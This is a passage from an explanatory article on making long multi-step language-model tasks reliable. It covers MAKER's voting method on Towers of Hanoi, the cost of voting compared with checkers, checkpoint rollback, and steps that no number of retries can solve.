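1. It samples an answer, and discards it if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
2. It counts each remaining answer as a vote. Only identical answers count as votes for the same candidate.
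3. It continues until one candidate is k votes ahead of every other.

Suppose the correct answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has probability 1 − p. Any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image has k fewer correct votes and k more wrong ones, so its probability is lower by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The correct answer therefore wins with probability

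p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes selects a wrong answer about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has about a 65% chance of containing an error. A lead of three reduces that chance to about 0.1%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of samples for s steps grows as s · ln s.

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves, then used the formula to estimate what the full task would cost with each. Among the commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected total, although GPT-4.1 nano was cheaper per token and o3-mini made fewer errors. Using this small, non-reasoning model saved thousands of dollars compared with the others. The final run used it with k = 3, took at least 3.1 million calls and made no errors.

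Most votes ended after three answers, but the vote on move 10,241 took 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some answers, the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one and so moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. These answers put disk 13 in different places in the new list, which split the wrong votes between two candidates and probably helped the correct answer win.

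### What MAKER assumes

MAKER's voting works only if, at every step, the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. The calculation also assumes the same error rate for all steps. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than this assumption predicts, at least when the researchers counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Some moves are therefore harder for the model than others, even though a person would find them equally easy.

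Discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long answer, the model considered moving disk 2 out from under disk 1. It counted three moves as legal, although the procedure allows only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit. The format test also rejected any position with a missing or duplicated disk, so MAKER had a weak checker in addition to the vote.

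The main objection is that the prompt supplied the solution. The procedure alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A few lines of code could follow this procedure, and could also have checked every answer exactly. Meyerson and colleagues respond that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a procedure reliably, separately from whether it can devise one. They add that when the prompt contains no procedure, models most often suggest this one.

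This is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but it means MAKER did not plan a million-step task. Someone also has to divide the task into steps small enough for identical answers to recur. At 99% accuracy per step, asking for 1,000 steps in each call would multiply the projected cost by more than 10,000, because a sample would almost never get all of them right. In an experiment on much shorter tasks, Meyerson and colleagues let the model divide the work itself. With enough votes, that system solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

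### The cost of voting and of checking

The table compares voting and a sound checker for a million steps and a 1% total chance of failure. It assumes that each correct answer has only one wrong alternative.

| Chance that one answer is correct | Lead needed in a vote | Average votes per step | Attempts allowed with a checker | Average attempts per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 5 | 5.1 | 4 | 1.01 |
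| 90% | 9 | 11.3 | 8 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 | 21 | 1.67 |
| 40% | No lead is enough | – | 37 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the wrong answer is more common than the correct one, so requiring a larger lead makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer. Sampling with a checker can still work there, because it needs only an occasional correct answer.

A better voting rule could not close this gap. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse systems that sample as often as they like at each step but never learn whether an answer was right and cannot revise earlier steps. Let γ be the difference between the probabilities of the correct answer and the likeliest wrong one, and δ the allowed chance of failure for the whole task. In the worst case, any such system needs an average of at least

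(n / 4γ²) · ln(n / 8δ)

model calls for n steps. In the 60% row, γ is 0.2 and the formula gives about 102 calls per step. MAKER's rule takes 230, so the best possible rule could save at most a little over half.

The worst case is a series of choices between two paths, where a wrong turn leads to choices that look just like those on the right path. Nothing later reveals the mistake, so the chance of choosing correctly has to be close to 1 at every step, and closer still in longer tasks. With a sound checker, the system can stop at the first correct answer. A task of n steps then takes the equivalent of n(1 + c)/p model calls on average, where one check is equivalent to c calls. If a check is equivalent to one call, the 60% row comes to 3.3 calls per step.

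An unreliable checker can require less compute than voting if its mistakes are independent. Suppose a model's answers are correct 90% of the time, and each check accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. Requiring four acceptances in a row is enough for a million steps and takes the equivalent of 6.8 calls per step, compared with 11.3 for voting.

If one wrong answer in 1,000 passes the check every time, at least one in about 9,000 accepted answers is wrong, however often the system repeats the check. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra as a verifier and found that its mistakes depended on the answer. It also treated naturally occurring errors differently from those inserted by the researchers, so a test with inserted errors may give a misleading estimate of how many natural errors get through.

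### Undetected errors and rollback

Suppose every step of a task doubles a number and adds one. Starting from 3, the correct results are 7, 15 and 31. If the second step returns 16 and the checker accepts it, a correct third step will return 33 from that input, and a checker that compares each result only with the previous one will accept that too. Every later step is then correct for its input, but the final result is wrong.

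A later step can repair the error in some tasks, but in others the error leads to a dead end. For example, a travel planner may accept the wrong price for a hotel at step 12 and find at step 40 that no flight fits the remaining budget. More attempts at step 40 cannot help. The system has to return to an earlier step, but the failure at step 40 doesn't show how far back the error is.

One solution is to check several steps together and return to the last accepted checkpoint if the check fails. Zhao and colleagues calculate the average cost of checking every k steps as

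(n / k) · (k + c) · (1 − e)^(−k)

where e is the error rate per step and the check never errs. Frequent checks cost more in themselves, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after an error.

A test of this used GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. Each calculation multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model made an error in 4.9% of steps, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. If each check counts as one model call, the formula gives an average of 33.6 calls per chain with a check after every step, 24.4 with a check every four steps and 38 with a single check at the end. With a check every four steps, the measured average was 24.2.

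However, the check was a program that combined the known constants into one formula, so it could have calculated the right answer itself. The experiment supports the formula for choosing k, but it doesn't show that a model could check four steps at once with the same accuracy.

Splitting a task into steps is not always necessary either. Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems, where each problem used the previous answer. With one call per chain, the model solved every problem in 64 chains. When it worked on one problem at a time and a model verified each answer, it solved all 70, but this took about 2.5 times as many input tokens.

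### Steps that no number of retries can solve

For a single request, retries cannot reduce the chance of failure below the share of inputs with p = 0. In a long task, the chance of meeting such an input grows with the number of steps. Suppose 1 in 1,000 steps is impossible for the model. About 63% of tasks with 1,000 steps then contain at least one such step, and those tasks fail even with unlimited attempts. A task with a million steps would contain about 1,000 of them and would almost never finish.

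If a step is impossible, a system that uses a sound checker runs out of attempts and stops, and all the results it has already accepted are still correct. If the system uses a vote instead, one wrong answer will usually win, and the system will pass it to the next step as if it were correct. Limiting the number of votes helps only if the wrong answers disagree enough that none wins.

A few failed attempts cannot show that a step is impossible. Liu and colleagues had eight models attempt arithmetic problems in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, 32 times each. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. It solved no multiplications with seven or more digits in 1,600 attempts at each number of digits, so its average success rate at each is probably below 0.2%.

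The researchers note that these failures do not prove a permanent limit, but a loop with 12 attempts per step would nearly always stop at such a problem. They tested whole answers rather than steps in a longer calculation, so the results don't show how often impossible steps occur in practice.

A developer whose system keeps stopping at the same step can try a stronger model or split the step into smaller ones. Multiplying one digit at a time, for example, may bring p close to 1. But splitting adds steps that each need their own check. If the share of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same, ten times as many steps produce about ten times as many undetected errors.
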